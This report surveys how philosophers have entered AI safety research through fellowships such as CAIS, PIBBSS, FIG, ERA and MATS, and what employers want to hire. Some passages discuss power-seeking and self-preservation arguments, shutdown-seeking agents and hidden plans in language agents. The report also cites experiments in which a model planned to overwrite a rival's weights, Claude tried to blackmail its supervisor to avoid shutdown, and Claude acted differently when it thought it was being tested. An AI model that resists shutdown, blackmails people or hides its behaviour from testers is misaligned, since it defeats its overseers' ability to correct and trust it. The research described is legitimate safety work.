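In June 2023 another fellow, J. Dmitri Gallow, released a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, which questions one of the main arguments for expecting a catastrophe. Bostrom had argued that almost any agent would seek to gain resources, preserve itself, keep its goals and improve its abilities as means to its ends, and that this makes disaster the default result of building a superintelligence.

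Gallow tested the argument with decision theory. If we know nothing about what an agent wants, we can treat its desires as random and ask which choices a rational agent would make more often than chance.

In a single choice between two known outcomes, an agent with random desires is as likely to favour staying switched on as shutdown, because every set of desires that favours one has a mirror image that favours the other. A sequence of choices is different. Suppose one door leads to a single outcome, and another leads to a room where the agent can choose between two more. Each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the favourite is behind the second door two times in three. If the room held nine outcomes, it would be there nine times in ten.

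Gallow found a bias towards choices that leave more choices open, a bias towards leaving less to chance and, as Bostrom had predicted, a bias towards keeping one's present desires. He found no separate bias towards the other items on Bostrom's list, and concluded that these three give at best weak support to the expectation of catastrophe.

A defender of Bostrom could reply that staying switched on and owning resources usually do leave more choices open, so Gallow's own result supports much of his list. How much depends on what the agent could do with the extra choices and on what it wants. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues had already proved that, in certain simple environments, keeping options open is best for most possible goals.

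We are also probably not as ignorant as Gallow's method assumes. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that some traditional arguments for instrumental convergence may fail if we know nothing about an AI system's goals, but they point out that we may know something about its surroundings. If people constantly destroy AI systems and replace them with better ones, take the products of their work and frustrate most of their aims, those systems would have much more reason to protect themselves and seek power. The risk then depends on whether a system seeks power at all, how badly people treat it, and whether the combination leads to disaster. Simon Goldstein was also a fellow, and Gallow's paper seems to have led him and his co-authors to argue more carefully, though they still think alignment could easily fail.

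### Whether technical researchers used the results

Thornley and four co-authors presented the main experimental follow-up to his theorems in 2025. Their method trains agents in small simulated grids, where the agents collect coins and can press a button that delays their shutdown. Ordinary training teaches such an agent to settle on whichever run length earns the most reward. Thornley's group instead reduced the reward each time an agent repeated a run length it had already chosen. The agents learned to choose between short and long runs more or less at random while still collecting coins effectively in each, which is roughly how an agent with no preference about when it is shut down would behave.

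This tests whether training can produce the preferences Thornley wants, but a grid with a few coins is far simpler than the setting of an assistant that writes software. The theorems are proven, so an experiment couldn't refute them and could only show that real systems don't fit their assumptions. That may well be true of language models, since nobody yet knows how coherent their preferences are.

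The discussion of Gallow's result has mostly continued among philosophers. Cappelen and colleagues call the matter unresolved and refer readers to Christian Tarsney, who has worked on power-seeking with similar tools. In *Will Artificial Agents Pursue Power by Default?* (2025), Tarsney concluded that the idea of convergence has some truth but may not predict much unless we know something about the agent's goals. He thought it predicted more about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power.

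Cappelen and colleagues describe recent experiments in which one language model planned to replace a competitor's weights (the numbers that training sets inside a model) with its own, and a version of Claude tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down. These findings are evidence against the view that AI systems will never protect themselves, but only weak evidence against Gallow's result, because it concerns desires drawn at random, while these models learned from human writing, which includes many characters who don't want to die.

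So the fellows' papers have led to few experiments by other people, which partly supports Ord's doubts. Thornley helped run the experiments that tested his theorems.

### Reception on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Halfway through the programme, the fellows posted their drafts on the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers that is linked to LessWrong. Philosophers normally show drafts to colleagues and then to anonymous referees, so posting there exposed the fellows to readers with different habits. In one draft, *Is Deontological AI Safe?*, D'Alessandro (2023) examined deontology, the family of moral theories that forbid some acts even when they would do more good than harm. D'Alessandro argued that the standard versions could lead an AI to do dangerous things, even though their rules against hurting people might make it seem safe.

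The sharpest dispute was over Goldstein's proposal for "shutdown-seeking AI", an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. People would get it to do useful work by making shutdown depend on finishing a task. If it became able to escape their control, it would use that ability to switch itself off, which would warn its makers before anything worse happened. Thornley's first theorem implies that such an agent has a reason to get the shutdown button pressed, so the proposal also needs an explanation of why the agent wouldn't threaten or trick people into pressing it.

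One commenter on LessWrong thought someone had proposed this before but couldn't remember who. Another agreed, said Goldstein's own citations showed this, and saw nothing particularly new or good in this version. Goldstein asked for other work that proposed agents that positively seek shutdown. The commenter replied that he hadn't kept track of the idea because it wasn't useful.

A second philosopher at the Center objected to this treatment. He found it odd that so many people were certain the idea was old when none could produce an example, and asked whether the new proposal might differ from the earlier ones in ways they had forgotten. When he refereed a paper he suspected was derivative, he looked for a published work with the same theory, and if he couldn't find one, he didn't call the paper derivative. He thought even an idea that people had long discussed in private was worth publishing,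 because others could then cite it.

His standard is sensible for a journal. But much of AI safety's early thinking happened in forum comments, mailing lists and conversation, so someone who had been in the field for fifteen years might correctly remember an idea that no search would turn up. A newcomer can't check another person's memory, so can't tell a real precedent from a vague resemblance. The veteran has little reason to spend an afternoon finding a reference for an idea he thinks is bad. Both were behaving reasonably by their own standards, but Goldstein still didn't get what he had asked for. A philosopher new to the field would gain a lot from one experienced colleague willing to say which old thread to read.

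Whether the proposal would work also doesn't depend on whether it was new. If the commenter was right that it wasn't useful, explaining why would have helped Goldstein more than claiming that others had thought of it.

Other exchanges went better. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini had argued that "language agents" reduce the risk of catastrophe. These programs are built around a language model and store their beliefs, goals and plans as ordinary sentences, so people can read what an agent is trying to do and set its goals in plain English. One reader objected that a programmer could wrap the agent's task list in code that stores the opposite of every task and reverses it when the agent retrieves it. The stored text would then read "Do not write a poem" when the agent was about to write one.

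The second philosopher accepted the counterexample and made the claim more precise. He replied that the stored sentences needn't have their ordinary meanings, as long as somebody who studies the program can work out how to translate them. This is how conceptual analysis should go, and the counterexample came from someone who thought like a programmer.

Another reader worried that the language model inside the agent might have hidden aims and quietly steer the agent towards them. The philosopher answered that this would be hard for a model that forgets everything after each reply. It would have to work out from a short prompt that it was part of an agent, form a plan, and store the plan where it could find it later but observers couldn't. Later evidence makes this answer a little less reassuring. Cappelen and colleagues report an experiment in which Claude behaved differently depending on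 whether it thought it was in a test environment. Researchers had told Claude about the test, however, so it didn't have to work out its situation unaided.

### Where the fellows went

At least five of the twelve have held posts in philosophy departments since the fellowship. D'Alessandro, previously a postdoc in Munich, is an assistant professor at William & Mary in Virginia. Laskowski is an assistant professor at the University of Maryland, according to MINT's *Nick Laskowski*. Goldstein and Sharadin work at the University of Hong Kong, whose AI & Humanity Lab announced a workshop on benchmarks for machine learning during the fellowship. Kirk-Giannini was already at Rutgers University–Newark, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Cameron Kirk-Giannini*. In 2025 he and Harding published their paper on what AI safety is. Long went on to lead Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies whether AI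 systems could have welfare.

Thornley moved into AI safety full time. By spring 2024 he was also leading a project at FIG, a part-time research fellowship, which made him one of the few philosophers able to supervise newcomers. The fellows who stayed in universities can supervise too, and can teach courses on AI that departments now struggle to staff. But philosophy lecturers also teach and write about other subjects, so counting all twelve fellows as full-time AI safety workers would overstate how much the fellowship added to the workforce.

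The organisers said in 2022 that they would be excited to run the programme again the next year if it went well. The Center describes it as a success, but its *CAIS Field Building* lists it among past projects and gives no reason for stopping. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the Center what it called an exit grant of $1,866,559 for about a year of running costs (Open Philanthropy, *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023*, 2023). The grant notice doesn't mention the fellowship, though a funder's departure could easily end a programme that costs over a million dollars.

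In 2026 the Center started another fellowship, which it presents as building on the first. The Center for AI Safety's *AI and Society Fellowship* (2026) offered $25,000 for three months in San Francisco, about the same monthly rate as in 2023. It was for scholars of economics, law, international relations and neighbouring subjects such as political philosophy. A decision theorist like Thornley would have had to write to the Center to ask whether he qualified. The Center particularly wanted projects that could produce early results within three to six months. The fellows selected included Christian Turner, a law professor at Georgia.

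## Fellowships that recruit from many disciplines: PIBBSS, FIG and others

The philosophers on the Center for AI Safety's 2023 fellowship worked mostly alongside other philosophers. A year earlier, a new organisation called Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems (PIBBSS) had put a few philosophers in a cohort with physicists, biologists and economists, and paired fellows with mentors who already worked on AI alignment. The organisers hoped that people who study intelligent behaviour in brains, animals and societies would know things that could help make AI safe.

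### The first PIBBSS cohort

In 2022, 121 people applied to PIBBSS. The organisers gave about 60 of them a work task, interviewed about 40 and accepted 20, roughly one applicant in six. Applicants needed graduate-level research experience but no background in AI safety. Six of the 20 fellows had almost no previous contact with the subject, and ten more had heard of it but hadn't followed the technical discussion. About five came from formal philosophy or the philosophy of science, making philosophers the largest group, just ahead of the physicists and the neuroscientists.

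The fellows spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk, then 12 weeks on a research project with one of 14 mentors, and were paid $3,000 a month. The program included two retreats, and fellows could work from an office in Prague.

In their review of PIBBSS's first summer, the organisers said they thought six to ten fellows had made interesting progress, but little of it was in a form that other people could read. When a reader asked why the review praised research without linking to it, the organisers answered that some teams had posted their work or sent it to journals, while others were still working or had mainly informed their mentor's research. They also suspected that academic incentives were partly to blame, because fellows who needed publications aimed for papers when a forum post would have been quicker.

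The other main failure involved machine learning. Projects that applied another field to today's AI systems had more trouble than projects about foundations, and mentors were less excited by the applied projects afterwards. About half of all projects were about foundations, such as what an agent is or how large systems of agents behave, and roughly half of these gained momentum. Philosophers and decision theorists already ask such questions in much the same vocabulary.

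An evolutionary biologist who wants to use natural selection to predict what a model will learn must first work out which parts of the comparison hold. Biologists explain a trait by how it helped animals leave offspring, but a neural network is usually trained by an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts a single set of numbers to reduce errors, with no population or offspring. Most of the fellows who managed to adapt ideas from their own fields to AI already knew machine learning, and the organisers admitted that their teaching hadn't given the others the knowledge they lacked.

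This suggests that a philosopher can join work on agent foundations fairly quickly but needs technical training before working on current models. The evidence is limited, though, because only about five fellows worked on each subject and the organisers judged the results themselves.

### How PIBBSS changed

The 2023 cohort had 18 fellows and 11 mentors. Nora and Dusan (2024), who ran the programme, report in *Retrospective* that the new fellows had on average about three more years of research experience than the first group. Each fellow now wrote three reports setting out a goal, a plan, how the work might reduce risk, and what could make it fail. Everyone spent six weeks together in Prague, and the programme ended with a public symposium. The organisers were much happier with this cohort's output. Running the programme took the equivalent of one and a half full-time staff.

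At least six of the 18 worked on largely philosophical questions. George Deane and Giles Howdle, for example, asked what would happen if an AI system treated itself as if it had beliefs and desires, the way we often treat people, and even chess computers, to predict what they will do. Such a system might learn to plan more effectively, and might come to seek power as a result. A philosopher can develop this argument without experiments, but finding out whether any real system does this requires them.

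Eleni Angelou ran experiments to test how easily she could steer language models with prompts. She then wrote about the problems of studying such models, comparing researchers who look only at behaviour, as some psychologists do, with those who look inside the models, as neuroscientists do with brains. Another project, on when a user would be justified in trusting an AI system, ended without any written work.

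The best-known result is a proposal by Gabriel Weil, a lawyer and assistant professor, to make AI developers strictly liable for the harm they cause, with punitive damages to cover risks too large to insure. He was applying what he already knew about tort law, which is probably why he could do the work in a summer.

In 2024 the fellowship moved to London. PIBBSS's *Retrospective* on that year lists 12 fellows, who were again more senior than before. Their projects used more mathematics and dealt more with current systems. Only about two of the 12 had clearly philosophical topics: how to search for consciousness in language models, and which concepts we need to understand minds that pursue goals. The organisers said they wanted a better balance between technical and theoretical work in future.

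The organisation has since renamed itself Principles of Intelligence (PrincInt), though the fellowship is still called PIBBSS. In early 2026 PrincInt advertised a summer fellowship in London paying $4,000 a month plus help with housing. The same announcement included two-year posts in Toronto for mathematicians working on interpretability, but nothing of that length for philosophers. PrincInt also ran a mathematics residency with Iliad, a group that organises conferences and courses on alignment theory. That residency has grown into Iliad's own taught course and three-month fellowship.

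Philosophers can still apply to PIBBSS. Its first winter cohort, of about 20 people, will work in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027. PIBBSS (2026) named the philosophy of science, the philosophy of mind and ethics among the relevant fields. If a quarter of the cohort are philosophers, as in 2022, there will be about five of them.

### FIG and what a part-time place can test

The Future Impact Group (FIG), where Thornley has supervised newcomers, began in 2023 and offers part-time work that people can do from home. *Our Vision for FIG* explains that most jobs on the world's most pressing problems are full time, in person and in a handful of cities. FIG's format suits people who can't easily move to Cape Town for three months, such as someone halfway through a doctorate or with a job and young children.

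In spring 2025 Future Impact Group advertised projects of five to ten hours a week under the heading "Philosophy for Safe AI". Each project leader set their own entry requirements. Thornley wanted a good understanding of decision theory and AI safety, and expected a blog post first and perhaps a joint paper later. Atoosa Kasirzadeh wanted skilled philosophers, preferably doctoral students, to help work out what "values" are when people talk about aligning AI with them.

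Other places under the same heading were for machine-learning researchers, not philosophers. Dan Hendrycks asked for people who had co-authored a machine-learning paper and could give at least 15 hours a week. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, wanted experienced machine-learning researchers, mainly for full-time jobs. Counting every participant in "Philosophy for Safe AI" as a philosopher would therefore overstate the number of philosophers.

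A FIG fellow who works five to ten hours a week for twelve weeks puts in 60 to 120 hours, or a week and a half to three weeks of full-time work. A PIBBSS fellow gets about 480 hours. FIG asked for at least eight hours a week in its next winter round, according to *FIG Winter 2025 Fellowship*, which is at least 96 hours over twelve weeks.

A mentor can test some of a student's abilities in a hundred hours. Patrick Butlin, a philosopher who studies whether AI systems could have moral status, asked his fellows to search the literature on how agency bears on that question and write eight to 15 pages. From this he could tell whether a student reads accurately, picks out the important ideas and finishes on time. Students also find out whether they enjoy the work without giving up a job or a doctorate.

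Twelve weeks of part-time work is not enough to learn machine learning from scratch, or to show whether someone can make progress on a question that has defeated other people. A fellow who tackled one of the open questions on Dai's list could spend most of that time reading before having anything to say, going by Thornley's account of how much reading they take. Another FIG project, on training AI systems to reason about decision theory, asked philosophers new to its subject to do 15 hours of reading first, which is a quarter of the fellowship for someone working five hours a week. A part-time place therefore suits people who already have the training and need a supervisor and a small, well-defined task. Future Impact Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* says the organisers expect most successful projects to continue past 12 weeks and can sometimes offer limited funding for this.

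### ERA and other current programmes

ERA, a fellowship based in Cambridge, covers technical safety and governance but has also taken philosophical projects. ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* describes 30 people. Chris Leong, who had spent years organising courses and other activities for the AI safety community, worked on the case for wise AI advisers. Bart Kubiak, whose degrees were in law and public policy, worked on the philosophical foundations of legal personhood for AI agents. The only fellow with a graduate degree in ethics, an MPhil on the ethics of AI, studied rules for giving outsiders access to advanced models. A student of computer science and philosophy worked on software that finds differences between language models.

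ERA mentions no philosophical training for the fellows who took on philosophical questions, and the fellows who had some training worked on other things. This may be good for everyone involved, but a funder who supports a mixed programme to get more philosophical work done can't assume that recruiting philosophers will achieve this, or that philosophers will be the ones who do the work.

The table compares the three programmes.

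| | PIBBSS | FIG | ERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Full time, three months | Part time, 12 weeks | Full time |
| Entry | Usually a doctorate, finished or under way | Set by each project leader | From undergraduates to postdocs in 2025 |
| Mentors | Alignment researchers | Philosophers, psychologists and machine-learning researchers | Researchers in the fellow's own field |
| Philosophers | About 5 of 20 in 2022 | No published figure | 1 of 30 in 2025, counting the ethics MPhil |
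| Known placements of philosophers | A few individuals, including a professor of philosophy | No published figure | No published figure |

Some smaller programmes are closer to philosophy. ValuesLab's *Student Research Fellowship at the Intersection of AI, Values, and Philosophy* pays undergraduates and master's students $2,500 for a semester of research, mentored by a philosopher or a computer scientist. The Better Futures Fellowship, which runs from 31 August to 1 November 2026, is about how advanced AI could shape humanity's long-term future. Its announcement, *Applications Open*, describes remote groups of four to eight people who spend five weeks on discussions and then four on a project. Oxford's Accelerator Fellowship Programme (2026), in AI ethics, closed applications three days early because it had received so many, which suggests plenty of interest in such fellowships, though not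 necessarily from philosophers.

### The case for recruiting physicists

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who works mainly on theory, would look for recruits elsewhere. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), he compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who loses his keys in the park but searches under a streetlight because he can see better there. He thinks they choose problems they can make progress on over the ones that matter most. He had hoped the field would settle on a sound shared approach and speed up, but wrote that this hope was "basically dead".

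Wentworth's explanation is largely about selection. Suppose two newcomers each get a three-month grant. One tries to work out how to learn what a model really knows when it might hide it, comes to understand why this is hard, and has no results to show. The other picks an easier problem and produces a tidy result. The second gets the next grant, and the first moves to another subject. Wentworth's remedy is to recruit people who can find a way into the hard problems. In his experience these are most often physicists, who tend to see somewhere to start when they understand such a problem, while others do not.

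Short fellowships are exposed to the selection effect he describes. PIBBSS introduced its reports and symposium to get more visible output, and its projects then moved towards present-day systems. *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, about a programme in agent foundations, says that the fellows had published no papers because they had no results yet. It adds that comparable projects that do lead to papers are mostly built around an experiment. A funder who judged both kinds of project by their papers after three months would drop the theoretical kind, whatever its long-term value.

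The case for physicists is weaker. Physicists learn to reduce a messy system to a few quantities and calculate, which helps a great deal in predicting how large groups of interacting agents will behave. It helps much less in deciding what a company's AI assistant should do for a user who wants to hide faulty brakes, because nobody disputes the quantities in that case. Physics doesn't replace knowledge of machine learning either. Some of the 2022 PIBBSS projects that tried to apply statistical mechanics and other sciences to current AI systems struggled.

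Readers of Wentworth's post raised other doubts. Someone who helps select participants for ML4Good, a series of AI safety bootcamps, predicted that few skilled physicists would be motivated to work on alignment, and that those few wouldn't produce good work. The bootcamps score applicants on several measures because their organisers had seen little connection between raw intelligence and good work over the long term. Another reader said that many people had concluded every approach like agent foundations was doomed because MIRI had lost hope in it. If that is right, talented physicists would also need a reason to think such work could succeed.

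Wentworth had praised Iliad's conference as a rare example of research going in the right direction. One of its organisers was flattered but thought Wentworth's dismissal of everything else was silly. The organiser defended several popular lines of work, including debate between AI systems as a way of supervising them. He also thought that alarming demonstrations of what models can do, though not deep science, probably influence policy far more.

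Wentworth's argument is more useful for designing a test for recruits than for favouring one discipline. A programme could give applicants a hard, vague problem and see who finds a first step, whether they trained in physics or philosophy. Thornley would presumably have passed, since he turned a vague worry about shutdown into theorems.

### Pairing a philosopher with a technical mentor

The alternative to pairing is to train people separately, with a machine-learning course for philosophers and perhaps some philosophy for engineers. One possible advantage of pairing is that a mentor can teach only the machine learning a project needs, while a course has to cover the field in general. The mentor can also tell a philosopher in the first week that a distinction makes no difference to any real system, before the philosopher spends the summer on it. And since the mentor wants the answer, at least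 one technical researcher will probably read the result, whereas Ord thought philosophers could not count on having such a reader.

The FIG project on decision theory shows how philosophers and programmers might divide the work. Its leaders wanted to train a model to tell good criticisms of philosophical arguments from bad ones, using a large set of labelled criticisms, most of them deliberately flawed. Applicants needed either programming experience or expertise in a difficult area of philosophy, but did not need both. The philosophers could write and judge the criticisms while the programmers trained the model, and neither group could easily do the other's part.

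Pairing also has drawbacks. Experienced mentors are scarce, and PIBBSS has considered replacing some of their time with feedback from other fellows and junior AI researchers. A mentor may also steer a fellow towards problems the mentor already understands, whereas Dai wanted philosophers to find those that technical researchers overlook. And a mentor with no philosophical training may miss a well-known flaw in a clever argument.

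Mentors seem satisfied. Of the ten who answered PIBBSS's 2022 survey, eight said mentoring was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done, including six who said it was better. In 2024, six of eight rated the outcome at seven out of ten or higher. In 2023, one mentor received pages of useful mathematical and philosophical ideas every week and had to give little guidance, which suggests that the fellow hardly needed a mentor. Nora and Dusan also let a few fellows work without a mentor that year and thought it went well, though they had chosen people they already trusted to work alone.

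Principles of Intelligence quotes Daniel Herrmann, a 2022 fellow who is now an assistant professor of philosophy at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, as saying that the programme helped him see how to connect academic philosophy with AI safety research. The organisation also reports 73 alumni in government, AI safety organisations and universities. Its first three cohorts had 50 fellows, so 73 may be close to the total number of people who have finished the programme, including any who now work elsewhere.

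Christopher Clay's *Where do AI safety fellows go* is an outside analysis of more than 600 profiles from nine fellowships. Three of the 31 PIBBSS fellows in his data went on to another fellowship, compared with 17 of the 84 from ERA. That could mean PIBBSS fellows find permanent work sooner, or only that they are older and already have academic careers to return to. Clay's published figures don't separate philosophers from other fellows.

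None of this evidence compares pairing with separate training. The 2022 cohort comes closest, and its results suggest that a mentor can't replace technical preparation. Fellows who didn't already know machine learning mostly struggled with projects on current systems, even with an alignment researcher to guide them. PIBBSS concluded that it should teach more machine learning before and during the fellowship, and give more weight to previous experience when choosing people for such projects. A philosopher who wants to work on current models should probably take a machine learning course before finding a mentor.

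## What employers told MATS they wanted in 2024 and 2025

The best public evidence about who AI safety organisations want to hire comes from MATS, a fellowship based mainly in Berkeley and London. In its first four years, MATS had 446 fellows, who typically spent about three months on research under an established researcher. Fellows need jobs afterwards, so MATS has a reason to find out what employers want. It interviewed 31 people in the winter and spring of 2024, and another 23 at the end of 2025.

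A job advert describes one vacancy, and the employer knows that applicants and rivals will read it. MATS promised its 2024 interviewees anonymity and asked about their needs in general, so interviewees could admit, for example, that they had no use for a kind of researcher who kept applying. But MATS classified researchers by how they work, not by what they studied, so its results are only indirect evidence about philosophers.

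### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

The 2024 study, by yams (a pseudonym), Jones and colleagues, uses three labels. Connectors link theoretical arguments about AI to experiments, and often start new lines of research. The examples are Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris, Evan Hubinger and Alex Turner. Iterators run experiments quickly and use each result to decide what to try next. They include Ethan Perez, Neel Nanda, Chris Olah and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety. Amplifiers understand the research well enough to do some of it, but are most useful managing people and projects or explaining the work to others.

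Most Connectors can design and run experiments, so the term is not a synonym for "philosopher". In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from January 2026, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd describes them as having both empirical and theoretical skills. None of the four examples made his name as an academic philosopher. Kidd told another podcast, Into AI Safety, that he once asked Shlegeris how to produce more people like him. As Kidd remembered it, Shlegeris suggested textbooks on game theory and evolutionary biology, along with history and psychology, but didn't mention philosophy.

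Some philosophers fit the Connector label. Elliott Thornley's work on shutdown, which combined theorems with experiments, is close to the definition. But a philosopher who writes the rules for a company's AI assistant is not obviously any of the three types. Low demand for Connectors is therefore some evidence about demand for philosophers who want to set research directions, but very little about demand for those who work on value specification.

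### What organisations asked for in 2024

The interviews lasted 30 minutes to two hours. Interviewees included senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts. The table shows the two kinds of people most in demand for each type of work.

| Type of work | Wanted most | Wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at large AI companies | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 FTEs | Iterators | Machine-learning engineers |
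| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 FTEs | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

Connectors appear only once. The companies wanted experienced Iterators to work through a long backlog of experiments, as well as questions that nobody had yet turned into experiments. They also expected nearly everyone to write very good software, because a weak programmer can get lost in a company's enormous codebase. Small organisations wanted Iterators too, but were less strict about experience. Organisations began to need Amplifiers at around 20 staff, because the founders could no longer manage everyone.

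In the discussion under the study, yams said that many interviewees had asked for something like 50 more Iterators, ten Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. Connectors would then make up 2% or 3% of new staff.

University researchers also mostly wanted Iterators, but they rated Connectors more highly than the companies and small organisations did. They study many kinds of AI, and they value work that relates today's language models to older ideas about intelligent machines. A philosopher who writes about agency in general is more likely to interest them than to interest a company team with a backlog of experiments.

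Many aspiring Connectors applied to MATS and similar programmes, but few organisations wanted to hire any, according to yams and colleagues, who concluded that the field might be attracting too many inexperienced ones. When asked whether their organisation could use another person with big ideas, one interviewee said the ideas would have to be really good, because many "idea guys" didn't have very good ones. Most organisations would still have wanted to hire an experienced researcher whose ideas had already proved useful.

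### Why a small organisation rarely wants a second Connector

Most small organisations exist because one Connector had an idea and needed a team to pursue it, and a second Connector may want to pursue something else. Several growing organisations told MATS that people with strong research vision seemed less willing to compromise, so they preferred people who worked well with others and knew a little about AI safety.

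Vacancies are a poor measure of how valuable good Connectors are. Kidd said that nobody was hiring them, partly because anyone good at the work is already well known and probably runs an organisation. He named Jesse Hoogland, Paul Riechers and, to some extent, Marius Hobbhahn as Connectors who had come through MATS. They now help to lead the research organisations Timaeus, Simplex and Apollo Research, respectively. One reader of the 2024 study thought that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they wanted was a bit like asking a company how many chief executives it wanted. The objection is a good one, and MATS accepted that it had deliberately said little about what new organisations would need.

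Training is also slow. According to yams and colleagues, people get better at reasoning about AI safety by doing a lot of it, preferably in conversation with experts, who have little time to spare. A good engineer from outside the field can become a useful Iterator after about six months of study, sometimes longer. If a Connector needs three years to produce anything useful, and researchers change employers about every three years, the organisation that pays for the training may get nothing back, even if the field gains a lot.

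It is also hard to tell in advance who will be good. The study suggests comparing Iterators by their published papers, code contributions, or speed on a programming test. A few interviewees thought tests of intelligence or programming would identify Connectors too, but most trusted only long conversations with several experts, usually over weeks.

The quick tests may not work well even for Iterators. MATS (2026) analysed its own selection records and found that scores on CodeSignal, a programming test, helped to predict who got into the programme but had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the fellows. The weak correlation is probably partly because mentors rated only people who had got in, most of whom could program well. Still, everything in the application together explained only 8% to 34% of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the cohort.

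A small employer has good reason to avoid this kind of gamble. Suppose one aspiring Connector in twenty eventually does as much good as 30 ordinary researchers, the other nineteen achieve nothing, and nobody can tell them apart in advance. On average, each does as much good as one and a half ordinary researchers, but an employer with one vacancy has a 95% chance of hiring someone who achieves nothing. A funder who supports a hundred of them can expect about five successes and has less than a 1% chance of getting none.

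### The shortage of supervisors

John Teichman, who conducted all 23 interviews for the MATS update, found that by the end of 2025 organisations lacked senior people who could supervise junior ones. Many had money, but a senior researcher can supervise only so many people well. Kidd mentioned a manager on Anthropic's alignment science team who had 18 people reporting to them.

Organisations responded by hiring mainly people who needed little supervision. A bad hire would take up supervision they could not spare, so they relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a reference from someone they trusted. One interviewee complained that every professor calls their students brilliant. A philosopher whose references come from a philosophy department is therefore at a disadvantage, even if those references are good. A fellowship can help by giving them a mentor whom employers know, though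 some organisations found three months too short to tell whether someone could work independently or had only done well under close supervision.

The shortage also makes it harder for an employer to take on a Connector of any background. If a senior researcher has time for only one more person, an Iterator may finish a useful experiment within a few months, while an untried Connector could take up that time for years. The employer may choose the Iterator even if it believes Connectors are worth more in the long run.

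Other figures from MATS suggest that people willing to supervise are less scarce than this implies. For its winter 2024–25 programme, 87 people applied to mentor and asked for a total of 223 fellows, but MATS expected to have only 80 places. Kidd said that 275 people applied to mentor in summer 2026, and that MATS turned down about 80% of them, including at least a hundred he considered good enough.

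Mentoring a fellow for three months, often for an hour or two a week, is much easier than managing an employee. MATS arranges the stipend and housing, and the mentor has no duty to find work for the fellow afterwards. Organisations are mainly short of people to manage permanent staff. A few of the larger ones could have supervised more people, but internal rules on headcount stopped them from hiring.

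Kairos and Constellation, which were starting a residency for competent generalists in 2026, also called them one of the field's largest talent gaps, giving programme managers, chiefs of staff and founders as examples. A philosopher who is good at running things could do one of these jobs, but that would not add to the field's philosophical work.

### The expectation that Connectors will be worth more

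Organisations still strongly preferred Iterators in late 2025. But most of the technical organisations Teichman interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the day-to-day experimental work. He added that producing people who can set research agendas may already be worth more to the field than producing more people to work on existing ones.

These forecasts deserve some caution. The people interviewed in 2024 disagreed about future needs. In January 2026, Kidd predicted that Amplifiers would be the most in demand within a year or two. When a reader asked how well the 2024 report had held up, MATS said it had not formally checked, but that the labels still seemed sound and the emphasis was shifting. It said the companies now wanted people closer to a mix of Connector and Iterator, or at least Iterators with extremely good judgement about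 what to try.

That mixture may not favor philosophers. Someone who can both choose an important question and direct many AI programs that run the experiments would be very valuable. A philosopher with no experience of experiments might choose the question well but not notice that the programs had tested something else.

### What MATS's own selection shows

MATS has published applicants' level of education but not their subjects, so outsiders cannot tell how many are philosophers. In MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, 28% of applicants to the cohort before summer 2026 were at doctoral level. The percentages for summer 2026 add up to only 75%, so they cannot be used for comparison. An earlier MATS survey of alumni found that 20% had a doctorate, but MATS did not give their subjects either.

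The scoring formula is more informative. In summer 2026, MATS scored applicants for its empirical track with a weighted sum:

score = 0.50 × research + 0.35 × technical + 0.15 × soft skills

It first multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant to the projects they wanted, 0.85 if it was from a neighbouring area, and 0.6 if it was distant. Half of the technical score was for machine learning, 30% for software engineering and 20% for mathematics.

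A philosopher who scores 90 out of 100 for research, 20 for technical skill and 80 for soft skills, but whose research is discounted because their field counts as distant, gets a total of 46, with 27 points from research, 7 from technical skill and 12 from soft skills. A programmer with relevant but weaker research, who scores 60, 80 and 60, gets 67. Without the discount, the philosopher would have scored 64. The discount makes sense for experimental work, since writing good philosophy papers is not much evidence that someone can run experiments. But it means that a philosopher who applies to the empirical track has to be far better than the other applicants at something, or have learned to program.

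MATS also has a Theory track. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 687 of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 expressed interest in it, and 36 of them (about 5%) received offers. About 6% of the 1,683 applicants interested in empirical work received offers. Applicants could choose several tracks, so these 36 did not all join theory projects. Only 19 of the 126 people with offers had not chosen the empirical track, so at least 17 of the 36 had chosen both.

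Of the 63 people on the waiting list, 39 had expressed interest in theory. MATS apparently had more good applicants with theoretical interests than it could place, although some of the 39 may have been waiting for an empirical project. This fits the 2024 finding that would-be Connectors were plentiful.

MATS named formal philosophy among the backgrounds of strong candidates for its autumn 2026 Theory track, along with mathematics, theoretical computer science, theoretical physics and economic theory. Two of the eight projects it described are clearly philosophical. One is about what it takes for a being to matter morally, and how to tell whether an AI system does. The other tries to make AI models better at conceptual questions, which people can make progress on by argument but can't check against an answer key. None of the eight is about which values a system should have.

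Another project is about when people can justifiably trust an AI system. Its mentor, apparently Abram Demski, formerly of MIRI, says that an applicant's fit is roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. If each skill is rated from one to ten, someone with a nine in philosophy and a one in mathematics scores nine, while someone with a five in each scores 25. He says that a person with great philosophical depth and almost no mathematics could still be an acceptable fit. They would probably struggle with proofs, though, while a mathematician with no philosophy might not see which theorems were worth proving.

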